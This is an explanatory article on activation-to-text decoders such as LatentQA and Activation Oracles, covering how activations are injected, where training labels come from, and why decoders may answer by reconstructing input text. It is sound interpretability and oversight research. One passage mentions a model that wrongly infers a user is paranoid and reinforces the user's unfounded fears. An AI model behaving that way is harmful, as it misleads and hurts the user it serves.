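# Where activation-to-text decoders get their training labels, and how they can answer by reconstructing the input

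## How a decoder is trained to answer questions about activations

An activation-to-text decoder is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about the internal activations of another language model, called the target model. Researchers run the target model on some text, save some of the activation vectors it computes, and give them to the decoder with a question such as "What is the model's goal?" Papers also call the decoder a verbalizer, an oracle or an interpreter.

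The method belongs to interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) criticized most tools in the field for returning scalars, single tokens or circuit diagrams, which take a specialist considerable effort to use. They named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, built a dataset of the same name, and trained a decoder for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for four models on about one million examples from a much broader mixture of tasks.

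### What an activation is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a fixed table; this vector is the token's embedding. In Llama-3-8B it has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers, and each layer adds something to every one of them. Write x for the vectors entering a layer, one per token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layer's work as two additions:

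u = x + Attention(x)

y = u + MLP(u)

The next layer receives y. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Both blocks add to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at layer 15 equals the token's embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

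In attention, the model computes weights for each token over that token and the tokens before it, and the weights sum to one. It transforms those tokens' vectors, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the token's own vector. Later tokens get no weight, so information flows only forward through the text.

Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" The activation at "Be" cannot hold any information about the question, which comes later. The activations at "color" and "sky" can take in information from "pirate" at every layer, and some of that information has to reach the end of the prompt for the model to reply in a pirate's voice. An activation at "sky" therefore holds the word's embedding, traces of earlier words, and whatever the model has worked out from them about how to reply, all of which a decoder receives as one sum.

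### How activations enter the decoder

Language models take tokens as input, not activations, so both research groups use placeholders. The decoder's input begins with a row of question marks, one for each saved activation, followed by the question. As the decoder processes this input, the researchers' code injects the saved activations by changing the vectors at the placeholder positions. Because the question comes after the placeholders, the decoder can use the injected activations through ordinary attention when it processes the question and generates the answer.

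Pan and colleagues save the target model's activations at layer 15 and overwrite the placeholders' vectors with them at layer 0 of the decoder. The activation window, the set of token positions whose activations the decoder gets, typically spans around 50 tokens, so the decoder receives about 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

Karvonen and colleagues add instead. Their prompt also states which layer the activations came from ("Layer 18:", for instance), and the injection happens after the decoder's second layer. At each placeholder they apply the rule

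h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the vector the decoder computed at the placeholder, and h′ is the vector that is passed to the next layer in place of h. The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing v by its length gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way as v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ scales it to the length of h.

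For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (8, −6), their lengths are 5 and 10. Then v/‖v‖ = (0.8, −0.6), and multiplying by ‖h‖ = 5 gives (4, −3), so h′ = (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1). If v were ten times longer, (80, −60), h′ would still be (7, 1). The decoder receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length, so any information encoded only in the length is lost. Overwriting h with v without rescaling would have put (8, −6) at the placeholder and discarded (3, 4).

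The rescaling is needed because activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on the related practice of adding vectors to a model to change its behaviour. An added vector of fixed length would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Matching lengths also lets Karvonen and colleagues inject unusual vectors, such as the difference between two models' activations, without recalibration.

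Their more practical reason for adding was that the decoder's own vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold during training when they overwrote after the second layer, and 20-fold when they overwrote after the first. The choice between the first and second layer mattered less. Injecting after the first layer rather than the second lowered performance by 1 to 11% on Llama-3.3-70B, and training loss did not differ significantly on two smaller models.

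Later work mostly supports addition over overwriting, though not rigorously. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that every run on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B that overwrote the placeholder did significantly worse, but it offers no formal comparison. Making the added term longer than h helped slightly overall and more on hallucinations, where the score rose from 79% to 85%. Overwriting can still work. Karvonen and colleagues used it for their decoder on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, scaling each vector to a constant length.

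### The training step

Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer, which is the label. In the pirate example, the decoder gets the activations for "What color is the sky?" and the question "What is the model's goal?" Another language model, given the pirate instruction, wrote the label "To sail the Seven Seas".

During training the decoder does not compose an answer of its own. It assigns a probability to each token of the label in turn, given the activations, the question and the label tokens that came before. Write V for the injected activations, q for the question and a₁ to aₙ for the tokens of the label. The cross-entropy loss is then

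L = −[log p(a₁ | V, q) + log p(a₂ | V, q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | V, q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

If a label had two tokens and the decoder gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, using natural logarithms. The loss would be zero if the decoder gave every token in the label a probability of 1. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the decoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The target model's weights don't change. After training, the decoder has no label and writes its answer token by token.

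Some of this loss has little to do with activations. The decoder starts out as a competent language model, so it can predict much of a typical label from the question and the label's opening words. For example, it can predict "Seas" after "To sail the Seven". The activations matter most at the few tokens that are hard to predict this way.

Pan and colleagues chose which layer to read from and which to write to by comparing the loss on held-out examples across 25 combinations. The lowest loss, 1.013, came from reading at layer 15 and writing at layer 0. They attribute this to the middle layers carrying the richest meaning, and to early writing leaving the decoder the most layers to process the activations. Writing the layer 15 activations at layer 30 instead gave 1.269. Reading at layer 0, where a vector holds little beyond its own token, gave 1.165. If these figures are averages per token,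 as their size suggests, the decoder gave the correct token a typical probability of about 0.36 when reading at layer 15 and 0.31 when reading at layer 0. Reading from the middle layers therefore helped, but the decoder did nearly as well with little more than the words themselves.

The decoder begins as a copy of the target model, and most of this work trains it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to the weights. For a weight matrix W, training keeps W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in the tall matrix. Pan and colleagues used rank 32. Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64, except on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they retrained all the weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-64 correction to it has 524,288 trainable values, or roughly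 3% as many. Training therefore takes little compute. A decoder for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

The decoder is a copy of the target model with an adapter added, so switching the adapter off gives the target model again. Karvonen and colleagues use this during training to run both models from one set of weights. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the decoder and the target share all their weights apart from such adapters. Starting from a copy helps because the decoder's layers already handle vectors in roughly the target's format. The decoder also starts with everything the target model knows about the world.

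### Why researchers added training

Trained decoders grew out of two methods from early 2024 that used a language model without further training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) patches an activation from one prompt into another designed to draw out its content. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the activation replaces the final question mark's vector and the pattern leads the model to put the activation into words. Patching in the activation for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) puts the activation in the position of a message and asks the model to repeat or summarise that message. On descriptions of simple text-game worlds, its readings recovered 60 to 80%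 of the information about the state of objects, about as well as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned that the computation after the patch can add information that was not in the activation. Chen and colleagues illustrated the same problem with an activation that the model decodes as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held the whole statement, or it may have held only "Mount Everest" and the model generated the rest. To address this, Chen and colleagues gave each output word a relevancy score, which is the difference between its probability with the activation in place and its probability without it.

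Untrained readouts are also unreliable. A model expects embeddings at its input, and activations from a middle layer look different. Pan and colleagues attributed the brittleness of both methods to this mismatch. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that 100 of 500 outputs from an untrained readout on scientific documents collapsed into repetition. Training adapts the decoder to the unfamiliar input. On six tasks that ask for a fact about a named subject, Pan and colleagues' trained decoder beat Patchscopes by an average of 38.2 percentage points. When asked which sport an athlete plays, it scored 90.4%, compared with 28.9% for Patchscopes. These results call for some caution because the Doc2LoRA paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint.

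The athlete task also shows that a high score is weak evidence of what a decoder reads from the activations. Suppose the target model processes a phrase containing the name LeBron James, and the decoder, given the activations, answers that the sport is basketball. The target model may have already retrieved "basketball", and the decoder may have found it in the activations. Or the decoder may have recovered only the name and supplied the sport from its own weights. Both routes produce the same loss and accuracy, but someone who can already see the prompt gains nothing from the second. To be worth using, a decoder would have to provide privileged information, meaning information about the target model that can be learned from its inner state but not from its input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) takes its title from this problem.

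## Where the answers in the training data come from

Nobody can look at a vector of 4,096 numbers and write down what it means, so researchers who train a decoder have to get the right answers elsewhere, usually from the text the target model was processing. A person, or more often another language model, reads that text and answers questions about it, and the decoder learns to give the same answers from the activations.

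Pan and colleagues modelled the LatentQA dataset on a dataset for vision models that was built by using ChatGPT and GPT-4 to turn pairs of images and texts into questions and answers. People can check those answers by looking at the images, but they can't check answers about activations this way.

### How o1-preview wrote the LatentQA dataset

Pan and colleagues wanted a decoder that could predict the character of the target model's next reply, such as its tone or purpose, from the activations of the prompt. Ordinary prompts are of little use for training such a decoder, because a model asked what colour the sky is will answer in its default style, which leaves nothing to describe. They therefore put an instruction, the control, before the user's message, the stimulus. The model's reply is called the completion.

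The dataset has 16,732 controls of three types. The 4,670 goals are instructions for the model's reply, for example to say a pun. The 3,359 personas are characters for the model to adopt. The 8,703 extractive controls give the model information that the questions draw on, such as a story about space or a fact about the 1996 Olympics. Slightly more than half of the dataset therefore concerns information that the prompt supplies.

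The researchers wrote the first controls by hand. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, produced nearly everything after that.

It first generated more controls, five per request. In the prompt, the researchers asked for dark and neutral goals as well as positive ones, and warned against themes that language models tend to default to, such as nostalgia, calmness and joy. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

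Next, o1 expanded each control into a four-turn dialogue. The user gives the instruction, and the model agrees enthusiastically and explains how it will carry it out. The user then sends the stimulus, and the model replies with a completion that follows the instruction. The stimulus must not hint at the instruction. For the goal of asking a question that creates a paradox, o1's prompt lists "I've been fascinated by brain teasers lately" as a bad stimulus, because a reader could guess the goal from it. The suggested replacement only asks whether the model has any interesting thoughts to share.

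Finally, o1 wrote questions and answers about each dialogue. Descriptive questions are about what the assistant is like or what it is trying to do. Reasoning questions are about what would follow in some other situation, such as how a model instructed to express despair through paradoxes should respond to a question about hope. The prompts require five pairs of each type and exclude questions that mention the goal or that a reader could answer without seeing the dialogue.

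The question and the stimulus both leave out the answer, so it can appear only in the control, which states it, and the completion, which demonstrates it. The goal prompts, which Pan and colleagues paraphrase, give o1 only the instruction and the model's acceptance for writing descriptive pairs, but all four turns for writing reasoning pairs. Both prompts tell o1 to focus the questions on how the model "should behave" given the goal.

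The total of 16,732 is probably the number of controls, not question-answer pairs, since ten pairs per control would make about 167,000. Karvonen and colleagues later drew 64,000 training examples from the same dataset.

### One item from control to label

One published item starts from a control, an instruction for the model to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. In the stimulus, a user who is hesitant about setting ambitious goals asks for advice. In the completion, the model tells the user to aim high and boasts that it surpassed its own last goal "without breaking a sweat". Pan and colleagues show three training examples made from this dialogue, each with a different activation window.

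In one example, the window covers the control. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the label is that they "briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory". The label paraphrases the control, with "briefly" for "brief" and "self-assured victory" for "triumphant hubris".

In another example, the window covers only the stimulus because the researchers use activation masking to withhold the control's activations. The question is how the model will express itself when someone asks about past difficulties. According to the label, it should recount them "with a flair of superiority and ease".

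In the remaining example, the window covers both the stimulus and the completion, and the question is about a hypothetical conversation on realistic expectations. According to the label, the model should suggest that others may need such expectations while the model itself operates on a higher level.

The user in the dialogue never asks about past difficulties or realistic expectations. To answer, o1 inferred what a model given this instruction should do in such conversations, and anyone who read the control could do the same.

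Some labels are much less specific. For a control about getting the user to reflect on mortality, one sample answer in the prompt is that the assistant "uses a calm, guiding approach" that invites deeper thought. This answer would fit many controls, so a decoder could produce it with very little information from the activations.

### What the labels record

The main target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote none of the dialogue. Pan and colleagues found that it did not always follow simple instructions of the form "Imagine you are" followed by a persona. Emphasizing the instruction helped, but they preferred to have o1 write the completions, which they considered more robust because o1 followed the controls better. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a proprietary model generated both the control and the question-answer pairs.

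This choice makes the dialogues consistent with their instructions, but the labels then describe an obedient model as o1 portrays it. Llama only processes the finished text so that the researchers can save its activations. It never replies to the stimulus, so nobody finds out whether it would have boasted or just offered ordinary encouragement. If Llama would have ignored the control, the label that the model should answer with superiority and ease is still correct about what the instruction asked for, but it is wrong as a prediction about Llama, and nothing in the pipeline would reveal the error.

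Including the completion in the window doesn't solve this, because Llama's activations then come from reading a boast that o1 wrote in the assistant's turn. Those activations may differ from the ones Llama would produce while writing its own reply.

A label that records the instruction also describes Llama's behaviour whenever Llama follows that instruction. Models trained like Llama follow many simple requests about tone and persona, but Pan and colleagues do not report how often Llama fails to. The labels are least reliable when a model's behaviour departs from its instructions, which is also when a decoder would be most useful.

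Even if Llama followed its instructions perfectly, its activations might not represent what the label describes. Suppose Llama processed "triumphant hubris" as little more than enthusiasm, and its reply happened to sound boastful anyway. The label would still mention superiority, and training would push the decoder to report it. Pan and colleagues warn that they may be training the decoder to hallucinate, because the activations "lack ground truth labels". They add that a model may interpret a prompt differently from a person, and that their method cannot correct such mismatches because they are built into the training data.

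The test data have the same limitation, because Pan and colleagues made them from 500 further controls by the same procedure. They found that the loss fell with larger models and with more training data, and concluded that larger models are better at decoding their own representations. But the loss measures how well a decoder predicts o1's answers. A larger decoder might improve because it extracts more information from the activations, or because it is better at predicting o1's answers about an instruction it has recovered.

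The failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA also casts some doubt on the decoder that Pan and colleagues released. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, a September 2026 paper on turning documents into small sets of model weights, was meant to compare its method with a trained activation decoder. It reports no score for one, on the grounds that a broken decoder would have made its own method look good for the wrong reason, and uses an untrained readout instead.

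Only one team reported this, in an appendix, and it did not explain what went wrong, so the fault could lie in the release or in the team's own set-up. The report concerns the code and the trained decoder, not the question-answer data, which Karvonen and colleagues used to train working decoders with their own method.

### What Activation Oracles train on

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a mixture of one million examples, itemized in an appendix: 64,000 from LatentQA, 336,000 yes/no questions and 600,000 text-prediction examples. They did not tune these proportions extensively. For the three open-weight target models, the activations come in equal parts from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers.

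#### System-prompt questions

Karvonen and colleagues treat the LatentQA controls as system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model. Half of the LatentQA examples keep the original windows, which cover the whole control, the whole stimulus, or the stimulus and completion together. The other half use a window of one to three tokens that ends one to ten tokens before the end of the sequence.

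The labels still come from o1, and the same labels are used for all four target models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5). The label about superiority and ease would therefore be the same for each model, even if one would have followed the instruction and another would have ignored it.

#### Yes/no questions

The yes/no questions come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 examples from each. They cover the truth of statements, factual relations, the sentiment of film reviews, the gender of a person in a text, whether one sentence is consistent with another, the names a text mentions, and verb tense.

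Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings of the question for each task, but not the answers. Two of the datasets already contained both true and false examples. In the other five, each example came only with a correct label, so the researchers put an incorrect label into the question for a random half of the examples. For a sentence about protesters marching through London, the question might be "Does this text mention London?", with the answer yes, or the same question about another place, with the answer no.

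The sentiment data date from 2013 and the sentence pairs from 2015, long before Qwen3-8B existed, so their labels cannot reflect anything it computed. One example pairs the statement "The city of Paris is in Italy" with the question "Is this statement true?" The label is no because Paris is in France, and it would still be no if the target model had the geography wrong.

In two thirds of these examples, the decoder receives a single activation, taken from one to five tokens before the end of the text. In the rest, it receives a run of up to 50 activations. Karvonen and colleagues vary the position because decoders trained on only one position generalized poorly. They favour single activations because a decoder that receives the whole sequence can solve many of the tasks by text inversion, another name for input reconstruction.

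A short window can still include the words that determine the answer. One of the published gender examples ends with "This text is about Max Landis", so an activation from near the end probably falls on the name or right beside it. In the sentence-pair task, the question contains the second sentence as plain text, so the decoder needs to recover only the first from the activations.

#### Text prediction

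For the largest part of the mixture, Karvonen and colleagues took equal numbers of passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Half of the examples give the decoder one activation, and half give it several neighbouring ones. The decoder must write out the tokens that come either before or after the part of the passage those activations came from. The number of tokens to predict is 1 to 20 in the paper's main text but 1 to 50 in its appendix.

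The label for this task is the neighbouring text, so researchers can make as many examples as they like without writing any labels. The window and the label never overlap, which Karvonen and colleagues say forces the decoder to rely on information in the activations instead of just reconstructing the tokens at those positions.

When the decoder predicts earlier tokens, the label is part of the target model's input. Attention carries information from those tokens into the window, and the decoder learns to turn it back into words. Half of the prediction examples use earlier tokens, so about 300,000 of the million training examples teach the decoder to recover input text. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained to predict only earlier tokens.

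Predicting later tokens is different, because the target model had not processed them when it computed the activations. But the model was trained to predict what comes next, so its activations should hold something like a forecast. The label is the text that the web page's writer or the conversation's participants actually wrote, rather than that forecast. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023, before any of the four target models were released, so the chatbot replies in it came from other systems. Karvonen and colleagues list "on-policy" text, which the target model generates itself, among the improvements they leave to future work.

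Text prediction also makes up 60% of the examples but a larger share of the label tokens. A yes/no label is about one token long, while a text-prediction label averages about 10 tokens if lengths range from 1 to 20 and about 25 if they range from 1 to 50. If a typical LatentQA answer has 20 tokens, between 80% and 90% of all label tokens come from text prediction.

The table below covers both datasets. In every row, the label would be the same if the target model had behaved differently.

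| Training examples | Who writes the label | From which text | Is that text in the activation window? | Does the target model's behaviour enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA, control | o1-preview | The control and the model's scripted acceptance; for reasoning questions, also the stimulus and completion | The control is | No |
| LatentQA, stimulus | o1-preview | As above | The control is not, but later tokens carry traces of it | No |
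| LatentQA, stimulus and completion | o1-preview | As above | The control is not, but the completion acts it out | No, because o1 wrote the completion |
| Activation Oracles, system-prompt questions (64,000) | o1-preview, through LatentQA | As above | As in LatentQA for half; the other half have windows of one to three tokens | No |
| Activation Oracles, yes/no questions (336,000) | The makers of the seven datasets; Karvonen and colleagues add the "no" cases for five of them | The text that the question is about | One token of it in two thirds of cases, up to 50 in the rest | No |
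| Activation Oracles, earlier tokens (about 300,000) | Nobody; the label is copied text | The tokens before the window | No, but the window carries traces of them | No |
| Activation Oracles, later tokens (about 300,000) | Nobody; the label is copied text | The tokens after the window | No, and the target model has not yet processed them | No, because other people or systems wrote them |

### Labels about the user

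Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research laboratory Transluce trained decoders to extract from activations what a model assumes about its user. Their paper, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, also presents datasets for identifying these assumptions.

They give the example of a model that wrongly infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. A label written from the conversation alone would give a careful reader's judgement, perhaps that the user is anxious, but someone auditing the model needs to know that it inferred paranoia. When users state their age or occupation, the model's inference will usually match the text, so a label taken from either would train the decoder in the same way.

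A test of whether a decoder reads beliefs must therefore involve the model as well as the facts about its users. Choi and colleagues report that their decoder predicted how the model behaved under targeted edits, including interventions on its internal circuits, and that it outperformed direct questioning and transferred to new contexts. The circuit-level result is the most relevant because those edits change the model's computation without changing the words of the conversation. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train their decoder directly to predict what the model will do.

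## Why labels written from the text allow input reconstruction

A decoder can answer the LeBron James question correctly by recovering his name from the activations and supplying the sport on its own. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes such text reconstruction as a confound that makes decoders hard to evaluate, because a decoder that only reconstructs text can match a hypothetical "true" oracle.

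### The formal argument

The following argument is derived from definitions, not from experiments. Let x be the full input text, W the target model's weights, and h the activations that the decoder receives. The model computes activations without randomness, so x and W together determine h. Let q be the question and y = g(x, q) the label, where g stands for whoever reads the text and answers q.

All of a decoder's training examples come from one target model, so W never changes and h depends on x alone. Anyone who knows x could run the model and compute h, so h contains no information about y that isn't in x.

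Write H(y | x, q) for the conditional entropy of the label, which is the average loss of the best possible predictor that knows x and q. Because h is a function of x,

H(y | h, q) ≥ H(y | x, q)

This is a form of the data-processing inequality, under which processing can remove information but not add it. If h is different for every x, then h identifies x and the two sides are equal. A decoder that reconstructs x and makes the best prediction from x and q then has a loss of H(y | x, q), the lowest any decoder can reach. A decoder that reads the target model's computed results can match this loss but not go below it, so the two decoders cannot be distinguished by their training loss.

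The lowest possible loss would be zero if x and q determined y, but real labels also depend on choices that o1-preview made, such as wording. Suppose the control is "Be a pirate" or "Be a wizard" with equal probability, and o1-preview has two equally likely ways to word the answer for each. For a decoder that ignores the activations, all four labels are equally likely, so its lowest possible loss is ln 4 = 1.39. A decoder that recovers the control has only two possible labels left, which lowers this to ln 2 = 0.69. No decoder can get below 0.69, because Llama's activations contain no information about which wording o1-preview picked. o1-preview also wrote the completion, so when the window ends before the completion, it counts as another of these choices.

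The argument has a precedent in research on probes, which are models trained to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved that the vectors of BERT, an early language model, cannot hold more information about such a property than the sentence itself, and that they hold exactly as much if every vector is unique. BERT's vectors yielded a higher estimate of part-of-speech information than a baseline given only the word in just five of eleven languages.

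Pimentel and colleagues also argued that, in terms of information, a probe that has learned the task is no different from one that finds the answer encoded in the vectors. They therefore recommended using the best-performing probe available. That is reasonable for measuring how much information a vector holds, but it doesn't help establish what the target model computed. A decoder with 8 billion parameters is a very powerful probe that can do much of the computation itself.

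They suggested that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. The two kinds of decoder could still differ in how easy it is to extract the information they rely on. If Llama's activations already plainly represent that it will speak like a pirate, the decoder may learn to use that signal before it learns to recover the instruction. The derivation shows only that the lowest possible loss is the same for both kinds, so which one training produces is an empirical question.

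### How much of the input can be recovered

The tie is exact only if h identifies x. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that it almost always does. Their theorem covers models of the usual design that start from random weights and are trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps. With probability one, such a model is injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last token.

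The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can carry the first token on which they differ to the last position. Random weights therefore give the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. This remains true after training because a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with zero volume.

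Someone could still build a model that violates the theorem, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. To test real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same last-token vector at any layer. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.129 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting two vectors as equal.

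The last token's vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, including a control that lies outside the activation window, so in principle activation masking removes none of the information. The theorem does not quite cover Activation Oracles, because their injection rule discards each vector's length. The decoder could not distinguish two prompts whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, although this seems unlikely to happen.

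The injectivity theorem is compatible with the common view that language models discard information, because the theorem covers only sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models are not invertible in the strict sense, since attention, normalization and the MLP's linear steps can all map different vectors to the same result. They are invertible on a restricted set of inputs. In practice, the paper calls a model invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

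One such method is SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. It recovers the prompt one token at a time by running the model on candidates for the next token and keeping the one whose activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But it needs the target model's weights and the activations at every position. Exact recovery from the activation at the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

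A trained decoder does no such search, so what it can recover has to be measured separately. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that converts a single last-token vector into input for a language model, which then generates a reconstruction of the original text. For 16-token Wikipedia passages and Llama-3.1-8B, the reconstruction scored 0.48 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token ones. The reconstructions preserved the topic much better, with a topic score of 0.91 at 16 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues trained on vectors paired with unrelated passages, performance collapsed, so the language model was not simply generating plausible text.

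One passage in their tests was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films. The reconstruction kept the subject and most of the wording but referred to the 80th awards and 14 films. A decoder with a reconstruction this accurate could answer questions about the topic correctly but would get the numbers wrong. Many LatentQA labels about goals and personas require only the gist. To answer that a model "briefly highlights a sense of self-assured victory", a decoder needs to recover something like "be boastful", not the exact phrase "triumphant hubris". Labels for the extractive controls, such as a fact about the 1996 Olympics, require more exact recovery.

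LatentQA windows also typically supply around 50 vectors rather than one, which should make reconstruction easier. Reconstruction is still imperfect in practice, so the tie in the formal argument is only approximate. When the exact wording is hard to recover, a decoder that reads a computed result could have a lower loss than one that reconstructs the input.

### Four sources of a right answer

A decoder can answer correctly by using words inside the activation window, earlier words that attention has carried into it, a result the target model computed, or the decoder's own knowledge. The table illustrates these sources with the text "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", the question "What is the model's goal?" and the label "To sail the Seven Seas".

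| Source | Window includes "Be a pirate" | Window covers only "What color is the sky?" |
|---|---|---|
| Words inside the window | The activation at "pirate" includes the word's embedding | These words give no hint of a pirate |
| Earlier words carried in by attention | The decoder does not need them | The activations at "color" and "sky" can carry traces of "pirate" |
| A result the target model computed | Llama may have prepared to reply in a pirate's voice | The same |
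| The decoder's own knowledge | Pirates sail the Seven Seas | The same |

The prompt doesn't mention the Seven Seas, and Llama is unlikely to represent them when asked about the sky. When the control is visible, the simplest explanation of a correct answer is that the decoder recovers "pirate" and supplies the rest from what it learned in training.

Pan and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They introduced activation masking to stop the decoder from taking a shortcut by reading the embeddings of the control's tokens. They expected the masked examples to remain solvable because the stimulus tokens attend to the control and so "retain some signal" from it. But that signal could be a copy of the word "pirate" or a decision about how to reply. Masking prevents the decoder from reading the word's own activation, but it doesn't show which of these two signals the decoder uses.

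The instruction and Llama's plan differ only if Llama is about to ignore the instruction. In that case, the label rewards a decoder that recovers "pirate" from the instruction and penalizes one that correctly reads Llama's plan to answer plainly.

### Labels about behaviour

The ambiguity remains even if the labels record what the target model actually does. Let y = b(x, W, q), where b records, for example, whether Llama replied in a pirate's voice. These labels are correct even when Llama ignores its instructions, but W is still the same in every example, so y depends only on x and q, apart from any randomness in sampling the reply. The earlier derivation therefore applies with b in place of g.

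To take advantage of this, a decoder would have to reconstruct the prompt and then work out how the target would respond. The decoder starts as a copy of the target, so it is well equipped to do both. Even a decoder that predicts the target's behaviour perfectly may therefore be recomputing that behaviour instead of reading it from the activations.

Decoders may not recover the prompt and repeat the target's computation in full. A Llama-3-8B decoder has only 32 layers in which to do both and put the result into words. If the target's activations at layer 15 already encode how it will reply, reading the reply from them is probably easier than reconstructing it from the prompt. If they don't, the decoder might continue the computation from those activations, since its layers closely resemble the target's. Its answer would then predict the target's behaviour well but give a misleading account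 of what layer 15 encoded.

A definition of privileged information has to account for this problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* takes the term from the philosopher William Alston, who used it in 1971 for knowledge of an agent's state that others cannot directly observe. For language models, the paper counts information as privileged if someone can get it by inspecting internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. This condition is stricter than absence from the input text because it also excludes anything that prompting the model would reveal.

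On either definition, what counts as privileged depends on what the observer lacks. Someone with x, W and unlimited computing power could derive h, so nothing in h would be new to them. A decoder could instead help someone who has only the prompt, because they cannot work out how an unfamiliar set of weights will process it.

A test can therefore separate the two kinds of decoder by keeping x fixed and varying W. Suppose one copy of Llama has been trained to talk like a pirate whenever someone mentions the sky, and another has not. Both receive the prompt "What color is the sky?", and the decoder is asked how the model will reply. A decoder that only reconstructs the input recovers the same text both times, so it gives the same answer for both models and is wrong about one of them. If the two models are equally common, its loss cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a decoder that reads the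 difference from the activations can reach zero. The inequality from the formal argument no longer holds, because h now depends on W as well as x.

Recomputing the result does not help either, because the decoder's own weights do not include the change. If the decoder had learned the same new behaviour, it could again answer from its own weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* proposes a related test on inputs to which the target and the decoder would respond differently. If receiving the target's activations changes the decoder's response, that suggests the decoder is using information from them.

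Karvonen and colleagues test their decoders on fine-tuned models whose secrets appear nowhere in the prompt, and on differences between two models' activations for the same prompt. They trained the decoders only on activations from the original models. Nothing in training rewarded sensitivity to a change in the weights W, so any success on these tests has to come from generalization. Failure is harder to interpret, because the relevant information may not be present in a readable form at the chosen layer and position.

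Editing the target's internal circuits, as Choi and colleagues did, breaks the link between x and h in the same way and requires no second model.

### When reconstruction is useful

Someone who has the activations but not the prompt learns a lot from a reconstruction. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that systems that store or transmit hidden states are effectively handling the user's text and should meet the data-protection obligations that apply to it.

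Knowing which parts of a prompt can be recovered from which activations can be useful even to someone who has the prompt. If a decoder recovers "pirate" from the activation at "sky", attention has carried the instruction to that position, which is a fact about how the model processes the prompt. The injectivity theorem limits what this can show, because every later position identifies the earlier text in principle. It is therefore more informative to compare how easily a decoder can recover something from different positions or layers. In the Rep2Text experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, Zhao and colleagues recovered sentence structure best around layer 10 and named entities best around layer 15.

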